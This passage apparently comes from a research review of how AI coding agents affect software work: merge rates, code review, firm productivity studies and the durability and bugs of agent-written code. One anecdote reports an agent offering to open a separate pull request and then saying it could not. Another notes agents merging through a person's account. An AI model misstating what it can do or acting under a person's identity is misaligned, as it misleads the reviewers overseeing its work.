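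Merge rates also depend on the task. Across all agents in AIDev, projects merged 84% of changes to documentation, 79% of changes to the set-up of automated checks, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of attempts to make code faster. Some of this variation reflects which agent did the work. Codex, which has the highest merge rate overall, wrote about two-thirds of the documentation changes but just over half of the bug fixes. The gap between documentation and bug fixes is 10 percentage points among Codex's pull requests, compared with 20 across all agents.

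Mazloomzadeh and colleagues sorted the work in the Python projects they studied into finer groups and found a similar pattern. Library updates, typo corrections and changes to build settings did well, while new functions and changes that connect a program to a language model did worse. A maintainer can check a typo correction at a glance but has to know what the program is for to judge a new function.

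### Why projects turn changes down

Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected pull requests to find the main reason for each rejection. The most common reason was that nobody had engaged with the change before it was closed (38%). Another 23% duplicated work in a different pull request, and 17% failed the project's automated checks. In 4% of cases, maintainers said they did not want the feature. They rarely rejected a change because the code was wrong (3%) or incomplete (2%).

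In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined how many rejections were the agent's fault. They used projects with at least 500 stars and left out pull requests without any human comments. Of 353 rejections, 35.7% showed a clear technical failure, 31.2% came from the project's workflow (for example, another change had made the work unnecessary), and 33.1% had no visible reason. The last group would include bad patches that a maintainer closed without giving a reason, so agent failures could account for anywhere from about 36% to 69% of rejections.

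The same study looked at 364 merged pull requests. Projects merged 79.1% of them without any visible request for changes. In 7.7% the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer added commits before merging. The reviewers mostly supplied missing tests, fixed settings or enforced project conventions. They helped in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests and in one of Codex's 167.

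These outcomes look better for agents than those in METR's study, where maintainers would have refused about half of the patches that passed the tests. METR's maintainers reviewed every patch they received from someone else's agent, whereas operators on GitHub choose which results to submit and often decide whether to merge them. In AIDev, the median time to a decision was 13 hours for Copilot but under an hour for Codex, which is faster than most busy maintainers would respond to a stranger.

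### What happened when Claude Fable 5 disappeared

If merge rates measured code quality, a better model should get more of its changes merged. Comparing users of different models can't test this, because people choose their own models and tasks. A fairer comparison became possible in June 2026, when a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to Claude Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it. The cutoff lasted 19 days, from June 12 to July 1.

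In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had opened pull requests naming Fable 5 during those three days. Most of their work during the suspension named Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. Hua compared the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. If the merge rate fell by two points among Fable 5 users when the model was suspended, and by one point in the control group over the same days, the estimated effect of losing the model would be a one-point drop.

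In full, the calculation is:

$$M_{it} = a_i + d_t + b\,B_{it} + f\,F_{it} + r\,R_{it} + e_{it}$$

*M* is 1 if a pull request by developer *i* on day *t* reached the main codebase within seven days, and 0 if it didn't. The term *a* accounts for each developer's usual merge rate, *d* for anything that affected everybody on that day, and *e* for chance. *B*, *F* and *R* mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests before the release, during the first three days of access, and after access returned. The numbers *b*, *f* and *r* are the differences between the merge rate in each of these periods and the rate during the suspension, so the effect of access is the average of *f* and *r*.

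Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The result is compatible with no effect and rules out a gain much above four points. As a check, Hua compared two periods when nobody had Fable 5, the weeks before its release and the suspension. The difference should be zero, but the estimate was −2.6 points. Although the interval for that estimate includes zero, the check shows that drift unrelated to the model could be as large as the effect.

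Developers with access to Fable 5 also didn't always use it. The model appeared in 82% of the group's pull requests at first, but in only 27% after the suspension ended. Scaling the estimate up to reflect only pull requests that used the model gives 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0, so a moderate gain is still possible. One of the many alternative calculations, which included all of the developers' pull requests and counted each developer equally, did find a statistically significant effect of 3.6 points.

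The data also cover a small part of these developers' work. Hua could identify the model only when the pull request description named it, which happened in about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests.

Five ordinary model upgrades between April and September 2026 provide a more precise estimate. Hua compared the week before each release with the week after for 1,208 developers who switched to a new Claude model. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2), and the estimate was negative for all five upgrades. The share of pull requests that failed an automated check also barely changed. This comparison is weaker evidence than the suspension in one respect, because the developers chose when to switch. However, eager early users would be more likely to make a new model look good than bad.

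### When the operator is also the maintainer

Hua looked up who had merged 2,019 of the pull requests from the suspension analysis. In 95% of cases, the pull request's author had merged it, and 90% of them had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour, whichever model the developers were using.

About 70% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests were in repositories that the author owned, where self-merging is expected. But when authors with no public role in a project had changes merged, they also did the merging themselves 94% of the time. Many of them must have had permissions that GitHub doesn't display.

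At the shop, the developer would ask an agent for the export, look at the result, open a pull request and merge it before lunch. The pull request is useful even if nobody else reads it, because it starts the automated checks and leaves a record. A failed check doesn't always prevent a merge, though. Around the upgrades, 85% of pull requests ran checks, and 19% of those had at least one failure, or about 16% of all pull requests. Only about 6% of all pull requests went unmerged, so developers merged at least one in ten after a failed check. They may have fixed the fault first or decided that it didn't matter.

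Self-merging also limits how much a better model can raise the merge rate. In the week before they switched to an upgraded model, developers already got 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days, and 84% of the developers got every one merged. Even a perfect model could add only 5.5 percentage points. The real limit is lower, since some of the remaining pull requests were probably duplicates or experiments that nobody should merge.

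Hua tried measures with more room to rise. The share of pull requests merged within an hour stayed at about three-quarters, and the merge rate did not rise among developers who had at least one unmerged pull request. Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do, and that benchmarks test only part of the job.

A better model could also reduce the operator's work without changing the merge rate, because an operator usually opens a pull request after steering the agent to a result they like. The working time that Fable 5 saved in METR's pilot, for example, wouldn't affect the merge rate, though it might lead to more finished work. After the upgrades, the number of merged pull requests per week rose by 2.4% compared with developers who didn't switch, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%. The study is therefore good evidence that higher benchmark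 scores didn't produce a large jump in merged work, but weak evidence about the operator's effort.

Other data also show that self-merging is common, though less so in popular projects. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that submitters themselves merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. Developers already merged much of their own work before agents existed, and AI has increased the practice.

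Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a more reassuring trend in a different set of open-source projects. The share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human pull requests. However, the operator or author was the only person who examined the change in 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human ones. Agent pull requests therefore get more independent review than human ones if the operator counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the operator counts as the author. Counting the operator as the author seems more sensible when the question is whether anybody else has looked, because an operator who forgot to ask for a test with a second customer is likely to forget it again when reading the code.

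Agents seldom merge pull requests under their own name. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that an automated account had merged 54 agent pull requests, or 0.24% of those merged, and that a person had already finished reviewing 33 of the 54. But agents can act through a person's account. At the startup in *Who Approved This?*, agent sessions opened nearly all of the lead developer's pull requests, and the researchers had to search the session transcripts for approvals and merges by agents.

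The startup study therefore sets a stricter test of whether a merge was checked. Before the merge, a different account must have approved the exact version that was merged, and the latest tests on that version must have passed. An approval doesn't count if the code was edited afterwards. The test still can't show that the second account belonged to somebody who read the code.

### Reviewing AI-written code in established projects

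Large open-source projects get more outside scrutiny. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 active projects between 2022 and November 2025, each attached to a particular block of changed code. AI reviewers, such as CodeRabbit and GitHub Copilot, started 55.7% of the conversations, and people started the rest.

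When people reviewed human-written code, a conversation had 1.76 comments on average. With AI-written code it had 11.8% more, or about one extra comment for every five conversations. That increase is modest, but the number of comments is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading. The comparison also relies on only 6,519 conversations in which a person reviewed code from a recognisable agent.

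Some of the extra discussion is about the agent instead of the code. In one project, a reviewer asked for part of a change to go into a separate pull request, and the agent offered to create one. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it couldn't create pull requests, a limit that a human contributor would have known about before offering. The conversation ran to 16 turns.

### What developers do with an AI reviewer's suggestions

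Reviewers on GitHub can suggest replacement code that the author can apply directly. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if the author's edit made the line closer to the suggested code than to the original, and the edit survived until the merge.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Number adopted, approximately | 14,500 | 14,600 |
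| Suggestions about defects | 616 | 33,019 |
| Share of these adopted | 53.7% | 16.7% |

AI and human reviewers contributed almost the same number of adopted suggestions, though developers adopted a smaller share of the AI suggestions. Of the adopted suggestions that addressed defects, about 5,500 came from AI reviewers and about 330 from people. The table may understate how many defects people found, because it leaves out any that they described in words and left the author to fix. The drawback of AI review is that somebody had to sort through the suggestions, of which developers adopted about one in six.

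To find out why developers didn't adopt some AI suggestions, Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted ones that had received a reply. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI reviewer was still useful even though the developer didn't use its code. Other suggestions were unnecessary (16.4%) or went against the developer's preferences (10.2%).

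A second study gives much higher figures because it uses a weaker measure. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by AI reviewers in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But a developer can mark a comment as resolved just to tidy up a pull request, without changing the code. The paper also gives contradictory dates for its data, so it's unclear which versions of the tools wrote the comments.

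An open comment doesn't always mean that developers disagreed. They had replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments. In a sample of 470 of these discussions, developers accepted the advice in 114 but never marked the comment as resolved. In 112, they explained that the code was deliberate. For example, an AI reviewer flagged an alert for staying on the screen too long, and the developer answered that this was the desired behaviour. In 67, the AI reviewer was wrong.

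Experienced people did much of this sorting. Among the comments that authors resolved on their own pull requests, the most active fifth of each project's developers resolved 78% of Copilot's and 55–58% of Cursor's and Codex's. Less active developers resolved a larger share of the comments about defects than of those about design. Active developers also write more code and so receive more comments, so we can't conclude from these figures that a beginner would have judged the comments badly.

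### How much of review AI can take over

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human approval for most changes. Under its proposal, an automatic process would report on every pull request's test coverage, security scans, style and the agent's reasoning, and the agent would then sign off. People would still decide where a named human must bear legal responsibility. The case for this is strongest in open-source projects, where contributions may wait for weeks because maintainers have no time. Among rejected agent pull requests in AIDev, the most common problem was that nobody engaged with them.

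AI reviewers already do a large share of the work of finding faults within a piece of code. They comment on far more code than people could, and thousands of their suggestions have been added to real projects. An AI reviewer would have a good chance of noticing that the shop's download link never checks who is logged in. The data end in November 2025, and stronger models have probably reduced the share of wrong suggestions since then.

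Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the code and shared knowledge of the project, which AI reviewers in these projects rarely did. Over 95% of AI comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. With AI-written code this fell to 17%, perhaps because reviewers expected to learn less by asking an agent about its intentions. Authors adopted 76% of the human suggestions that shared project knowledge, such as which existing file to copy, a higher rate than for any other kind.

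A better model would not automatically have this knowledge. If the code leaves cancelled orders out of the export, an AI reviewer can't tell whether that is a mistake unless somebody has written down what the shop wants. Written requirements would let AI take over more of the checking, but a person would still have to supply them. An agent could also search for duplicate pull requests, which were 23% of the rejections, but whether a project wants a new feature depends on its maintainers' plans.

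These studies can't show how many faults AI reviewers overlook, because they count only the comments reviewers made. They contain even less evidence on AI reviewing AI-written code, which a process without people would depend on. Only 928 of the 278,790 conversations began with an AI reviewer commenting on code from a recognisable agent, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work.

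## Company data: much more code, few extra releases

A merged pull request doesn't reach users until it is released. At the shop, nobody can download past orders until a release puts the export on the live site. Three large studies from 2026 follow AI-assisted code towards release, on GitHub, inside 718 firms and at Microsoft. None of them assigned AI tools at random, so each relies on an estimate of what the same people would have produced without AI.

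### How the gains shrink on the way to a release

Demirer and colleagues combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of who used GitHub Copilot. They compared each developer's output with that person's average in the 11 weeks before adopting a tool, then subtracted the change for a matched developer a year earlier. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, after the first burst of experimenting.

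| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no figure | +30% |

In the paper's rounded figures, commits rose by a cumulative 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with all three kinds of tool. These totals combine results from different groups of people. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025.

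AI tends to write long-winded code, which inflates the first row, but that doesn't explain why pull requests rose by 148% and releases by only 30%.

The figures average each person's percentage change, so people who write little code count as much as people who write a lot. If a hobbyist goes from one commit a week to two and a professional goes from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but together they make 11% more commits. With interactive agents, commits more than tripled among the least active quarter of developers and rose by 62% among the most active quarter. A firm with full-time developers should expect a rise closer to 62%.

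Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make any tool seem to increase output. To gauge this effect, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for Docker, a non-AI program for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if timing explained that entire rise, most of the 109% rise for interactive agents would remain.

The evidence on releases is weaker than the evidence on commits. Most developers had issued no release in the weeks before adoption, so Demirer and colleagues had to leave them out. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. Claude Code runs from a command line, and the researchers suspect its users were more sophisticated programmers to begin with.

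Developers get credit for a release from any project they have worked on in the past twelve weeks. A developer who contributes to more projects therefore gets credit for more releases, even if no project ships more often. Interactive agents raised the number of projects by 26%, so they may have spread developers' work across more projects without speeding up any one of them.

### Why press accounts give both 20% and 30%

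LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) reports a 20% increase in releases, while MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports 30%. Both figures appear in the May 27, 2026 version of a paper by Demirer and colleagues, and the abstract of the NBER version (Working Paper 35275) also gives 30%. The 20% is the effect of interactive agents alone, and the 30% adds the 10% from autocomplete. For a firm whose developers already had autocomplete, 20% is the better guide to what agents add. The paper gives no separate figure for autonomous agents because their contribution to a release is hard to separate from the developer's.

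### Inside 718 firms

Public repositories leave out most of the software that firms write for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies such software using data from Jellyfish, a company whose product tracks the work of engineering teams. The August 4, 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million events, such as commits, calendar entries and completed tasks, from 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026.

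The firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and trial runs take longer at some firms. Chen and Stratton could therefore use difference-in-differences, as Hua did, with firms that hadn't yet adopted a tool as the control group. The comparison is fair if both groups would have followed similar trends without the tools. It would be misleading if, for example, firms tended to buy agents just as they were starting a big new product.

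Autocomplete and chat assistants had small effects on code. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton used records from Jira, an issue-tracking program. A team resolves an issue once the code for it is live, so the shop's export would count only after its release. The number of resolved issues rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the rise could be due to chance. The estimate rules out an increase of more than 12%.

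A gain of, say, 10% is still possible and would fit the 20% rise in releases on GitHub, because Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including engineers who didn't use the new tool. If half of a firm's engineers used agents and each finished 20% more, the firm's output would rise by 10%. Uneven use also helps explain why lines of code rose by 30% at these firms and by 741% on GitHub, where everyone in the treated group had adopted a tool and many had written very little code before.

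### Slower reviews

Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, on the French developer site Developpez.com, reports that review times rose 49%. A pull request can spend most of that time waiting in a queue, so a longer review doesn't necessarily mean more hours of reading.

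More pull requests alone would lengthen the queue, but the quality of the drafts seems to matter too. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study, reports that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed the same size.

The two effects multiply. Suppose a team used to open 100 pull requests a month and reviewers sent back 20% of them once, making 120 rounds of review. With agents, the team opens 123 and reviewers send back 40% once, making about 172 rounds. Reviewing grows by 43%, although the number of pull requests grows by only 23%. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue, but better first drafts would reduce the number of rounds needed.

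Pipeline Mag also describes a junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and he or she had time to look at the junior's work about once a week. Writing code faster can't do much to speed up a project like that. Some firms also tightened their approval rules after outages, which may explain part of the rise in requests for changes.

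Chen and Stratton have since updated the paper. The November 14 version covers 655 firms and includes data through August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Woodruff sees the new version as support for the argument that AI produces code faster than developers can read it.

### Microsoft's rollout

Microsoft gave its engineers two command-line agents in early 2026, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5 and had merged at least two pull requests in a recent four-week period.

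To estimate what these engineers would have produced without the tools, the researchers divided colleagues who never used them into ten groups. They fitted a statistical model relating the adopters' daily output to that of the ten groups over the previous 15 months, then used it to predict the adopters' output from January to April. The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and correctly found no effect.

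The 24% is close to the 23% rise in pull requests that Chen and Stratton found, although the two studies measure different things. Microsoft's engineers already had autocomplete, chat and an agent inside their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding another kind of agent. It also applies only to engineers who chose to use the new kind early.

Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more days. The researchers caution against treating this as cause and effect, because people may use an agent most in weeks when their tasks suit it.

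Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted merged pull requests, a stage at which the other two studies still found substantial gains, but didn't measure releases or finished features. They acknowledge that small, frequent pull requests raise their count and that it may miss added complexity. They disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the two tools.

### How a bottleneck limits the gain

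The three studies fit a simple idea. If AI speeds up one part of a job, the parts it doesn't speed up take a growing share of the time and limit the total gain. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR, gives a formula for this:

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

*U* is how many times as much finished work a person produces in the same hours. β is the share of time spent coding before AI, and *g* is how many times faster coding has become. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more code can make up for less of the other work.

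When σ is near 0, extra code can't make up for a shortage of human work, and every feature needs its full share of specifying and reviewing. When σ is near 1, extra code can partly make up for it. For instance, the shop's developer could have an agent build three versions of the export and let the owner pick one, instead of spending hours on the specification.

Writing and testing took 10 of the export's 20 hours, so β is 0.5. If coding becomes ten times as fast, those 10 hours shrink to one and the job takes 11 hours. The developer can then finish about 1.8 times as many such jobs (20 ÷ 11), which is the formula's result as σ nears 0.

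For σ = 0.25, *g* to the power of −0.75 is about 0.18. Halving that and adding 0.5 gives 0.59, and raising 0.59 to the power of −1.33 gives about 2.0. If coding took no time, the first term would be zero, and the result would be 0.5 to the power of −1.33, or about 2.5.

| σ | Coding 10 times as fast, β = 0.5 | Instant coding, β = 0.5 | Coding 10 times as fast, β = 0.3 | Instant coding, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
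| Near 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Near 1 | 3.2 | no limit | 2.0 | no limit |

The β = 0.3 columns may be more realistic for a whole firm. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which writing and testing code make up 25–35% of the work of producing software. At that share, making coding instant instead of ten times as fast adds very little.

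The formula also predicts how developers would divide their time. With β = 0.5, σ = 0.25 and tenfold faster coding, a developer who used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week would now code for about 6 and spend 34 on everything else. The developer would produce three times as much code and finish twice as much work.

### How far to trust the 0.25

The value of 0.25 comes from Demirer and colleagues, but they estimated it in a different model, so using it in Kwa's formula is only an illustration. Their model has a chain of stages from lines of code to releases, and each stage combines the previous stage's output with a fixed amount of human effort.

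If human effort is fixed and matters as much as upstream work at a stage, then with σ = 0.25 even an unlimited supply of code raises that stage's output by at most 26%. In Kwa's formula the limit is 152%, because developers who no longer write code can do other work. Real firms are probably somewhere in between. A junior engineer with free time can talk to customers or write specifications, but can't approve changes if the firm reserves that for one senior colleague.

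Demirer and colleagues chose the values for their chain that best fit autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. With those values, unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9%, and autocomplete had already achieved about that much by 2022. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they must also have helped with later stages. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving closer to the release.

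Kwa argues for a higher σ, at least at Anthropic, where the average contributor merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If σ were 0.3, that increase would require agents to make coding 114 times as fast, and Anthropic's researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds this implausible, puts σ at 0.5 or more, and estimates that agents have made the researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's note. Its result depends on a line of code being worth about as much as before, and Kwa says it could plausibly be worth less because the code is long-winded or barely useful.

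The firms in Chen and Stratton's data gained less than the formula predicts. With β = 0.5 and σ near 1, 30% more code should mean about 14% more finished work, and lower values of σ give higher predictions. Chen and Stratton rule out anything above 12%. The 30% is uncertain, but slower reviews are a good explanation for a shortfall. The formula assumes that AI doesn't change the other work. At the shop, review and merging went from 3 hours to 5 because nobody knew the new code. With coding ten times faster, the job would then take 13 hours instead of 11, and the speedup would fall from 1.8 times to 1.5.

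### Other explanations for the small gain

Firms may need time to reorganise. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers lost productivity and profits soon after adopting industrial AI and gained only later. If software firms follow a similar pattern, their benefits should grow the longer they use AI.

So far there is little sign of that. At Microsoft the gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be chance. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code on GitHub, the effect on commits levelled off and then jumped when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that better models helped more than practice did. But a few months is a short time to train reviewers or rewrite approval rules. If a firm lets only one person approve changes, its bottleneck comes partly from its own rules, and reorganising could remove it without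 better AI.

Another possible explanation is weak demand for more software, and app stores provide some evidence for it. Demirer and colleagues found that new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps are worse or people have no more attention to give, and the data don't show which.

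The number of new apps grew much faster than the number of releases by the GitHub developers. Newcomers may explain the difference. The GitHub study included only people who had written code there before, and its figure for releases covered only those who had already issued one. Someone who published a first app with an agent's help would be counted only in the app store figures. AI may have removed that person's main bottleneck, which was not being able to program.

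However, weak demand doesn't easily explain why reviews became slower inside the firms. If engineers had run out of useful things to build, they would have had more time for reviews, and reviews should have become faster. Weak demand could still explain the slowdown if reviewers were putting off changes that nobody urgently needed.

Releases may also have grown larger. If the shop used to release the export and the second currency separately and now ships them together, the number of releases falls even though customers get just as much. Chen and Stratton checked for something similar in Jira. They trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue and found that the average prediction didn't change.

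That check would miss extra work within an issue of the same apparent size. In a post about an earlier version of the study, Jellyfish suggests that teams may use the time they save for more testing, more careful reviews or cleaning up old code. Such work could lead to fewer faults later, but none of the three studies measured faults directly.

The data also predate the newest models. The GitHub and Jellyfish data end in March 2026 and the Microsoft data in April, before Claude Fable 5 came out. A model that writes better first drafts would ease the review bottleneck by reducing the number of changes reviewers send back. Hua's comparison of model upgrades found no rise in the share of pull requests merged, which is a reason for doubt, but it didn't measure how much work reviewers had to do. The November update of Chen and Stratton's paper includes some months with newer models, and Woodruff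 still describes review as the bottleneck.

The longer reviews are the best evidence that human work is limiting the gains, because none of these other explanations predicts them on its own. They show that firms currently rely on people to review code, but not that an AI reviewer would do the job worse.

### How much human work remains

The limits on finished work and employment give a rough estimate of how much human time each issue still takes. If a firm's engineers work the same hours as before and resolve at most 12% more issues, each issue takes at least 89% of the time it used to. Chen and Stratton found no clear change in employment, but their estimate for engineers is imprecise and rules out only declines of more than 13.8%. Even if engineering staff fell by the full 13.8% and the remaining engineers resolved 12% more issues in total than the original staff did, each issue would still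 take about 77% of the former time.

These are averages over whole firms up to March 2026, and people who use agents a lot probably save more. At Microsoft, 24% more merged pull requests in the same hours would mean 19% less time for each one, not counting any extra time colleagues spent reviewing them.

Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* discusses similar results from GitClear, a company that analyses code. In that data, AI users produced about four times as much code but delivered only about 12% more value. GitClear's Bill Harding attributes part of that 12% to stronger developers being more common among AI users.

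For one senior developer at Microsoft, the hours saved on writing code went into supervising the agent and reviewing colleagues' code. The developer described needing 5 to 10 prompts to clarify a coding task and several more to point out errors. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes, so a task with 10 rounds could take two hours or more. The developer still found this useful, because there was time between prompts for meetings and those reviews.

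Not everyone can do that checking. At Microsoft, junior engineers who used the agents increased their merged pull requests more than mid-level engineers did. Newcomers' output may rise anyway as they settle in, and the count doesn't measure how difficult the changes were. But if juniors with agents produce more code and only senior engineers are allowed to approve it, a firm will need more of its senior engineers' time, even though each change takes less human time to write.

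## Faults, security holes and upkeep after code is accepted

After a maintainer merges the shop's export, it can still cause four kinds of trouble:

- **Wrong behaviour:** the spreadsheet leaves out the tax on discounted orders.
- **A security weakness:** the export works for every honest customer, but the download link also gives out strangers' orders.
- **Difficulty of later change:** the file is correct and safe, but the code is so tangled that adding a second currency takes a week.
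- **Breakage of other code:** the agent renamed a function that a script in the warehouse still calls.

Researchers have measured all four, mostly in public repositories. Several first looked at how long AI-written lines last before someone changes them, which is easier to measure.

### How long agent-written code lasts

The code-analysis company GitClear raised the worry that AI-written code is disposable when it reported that, as AI assistants spread, developers were reverting or rewriting a growing share of new lines within two weeks. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, looked for the same pattern in code from agents. They collected about 110,000 pull requests that five agents and people had opened between June and August 2025, then followed 1,560 commits from each agent and 1,560 from people for three weeks. After three days,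 nearly half of the human commits still had every added line intact, a larger share than for any agent. Agents' code was also rewritten and deleted more, although the differences were small.

A large change is much less likely to survive with every line intact. In this dataset, the median pull request was 60 lines for people and 376 lines for Claude Code. If each line has a 1% chance of changing, a 60-line pull request has a 55% chance of surviving whole, and a 376-line one has a 2% chance. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Codex's code also lasted less well than people's, even though its pull requests were about as small.

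Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed individual lines instead and got the opposite result. They tracked 648,959 lines in 215 projects and compared agents' code with human code in the same project. By the end of 2025, someone had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones. Their main result is a hazard ratio, *HR*:

$$h_{\text{agent}}(t) = HR \times h_{\text{human}}(t)$$

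Here *h*(*t*) is the rate at which lines that have lasted *t* days change. The ratio of the agent rate to the human rate was 0.83, so if 100 of every 10,000 surviving human lines changed in a given week, about 83 of every 10,000 agent lines of the same age would change.

This result counts every pull request equally. If every line counts equally instead, the difference could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues show why the choice matters using an invented project with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the added lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests.

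*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), by the same three researchers, repeated the analysis in 88 versions. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more versions than chance would explain. Code from Devin, which works more independently, showed no reliable difference from human code. The researchers also applied the methods of five published studies to their own data, and each study's result changed when they altered a single choice.

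Even a firm answer would be weak evidence of quality. A line may last because it is good or because nobody has opened the file since, so the shop's leaking link could survive for years. Quick rewriting can also be harmless. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, functions and other named parts of programs disappeared after a median of 3 days when agents had added them and 34 days when people had. Some of the early removals may be operators tidying up just after a merge.

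### Bugs that someone had to fix

A later repair is a better sign that a change behaved wrongly. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for bug fixes that came within 30 days of a merge and edited at least one of the same files. They then used an AI model to identify which of these fixed a problem the first change had introduced. In a sample they checked by hand, 90% of the fixes it identified were genuine.

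Of 2,012 merged agent pull requests, 3.68% needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged changes, which many teams would accept in exchange for faster work. But if a team handed all its coding to agents and merged 123 changes a month instead of 100, the rise that Chen and Stratton found in firms, its fixes would increase from about 2.3 a month to 4.5 at these rates.

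*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 projects for longer, from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents' lines changed about as often as human lines overall, but bug fixes accounted for more of the changes. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. The rate of bug fixes was 49% higher for agents' lines after adjusting for project and file type, with an uncertainty interval from 5% to 112%. Reverts, which undo a change completely, were too rare to show a clear difference.

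Researchers usually identify corrective changes with software that sorts changes by their descriptions, which can produce large errors. Rahman and colleagues describe a keyword search in which "auth", meant to find work on authentication, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commits. As a result, preventive maintenance appeared to make up 29.7% of the changes to agents' code, when the real figure was about 4%. When Rahman's team applied Xia and Miller's method to its own data, whether agents' code needed more correction depended on how the team sorted the changes.

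Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched 2,275 merged agent pull requests in Python projects with the same number from people and checked which had introduced bugs. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to have introduced bugs as the human ones, or less likely, and most of the differences could be due to chance.

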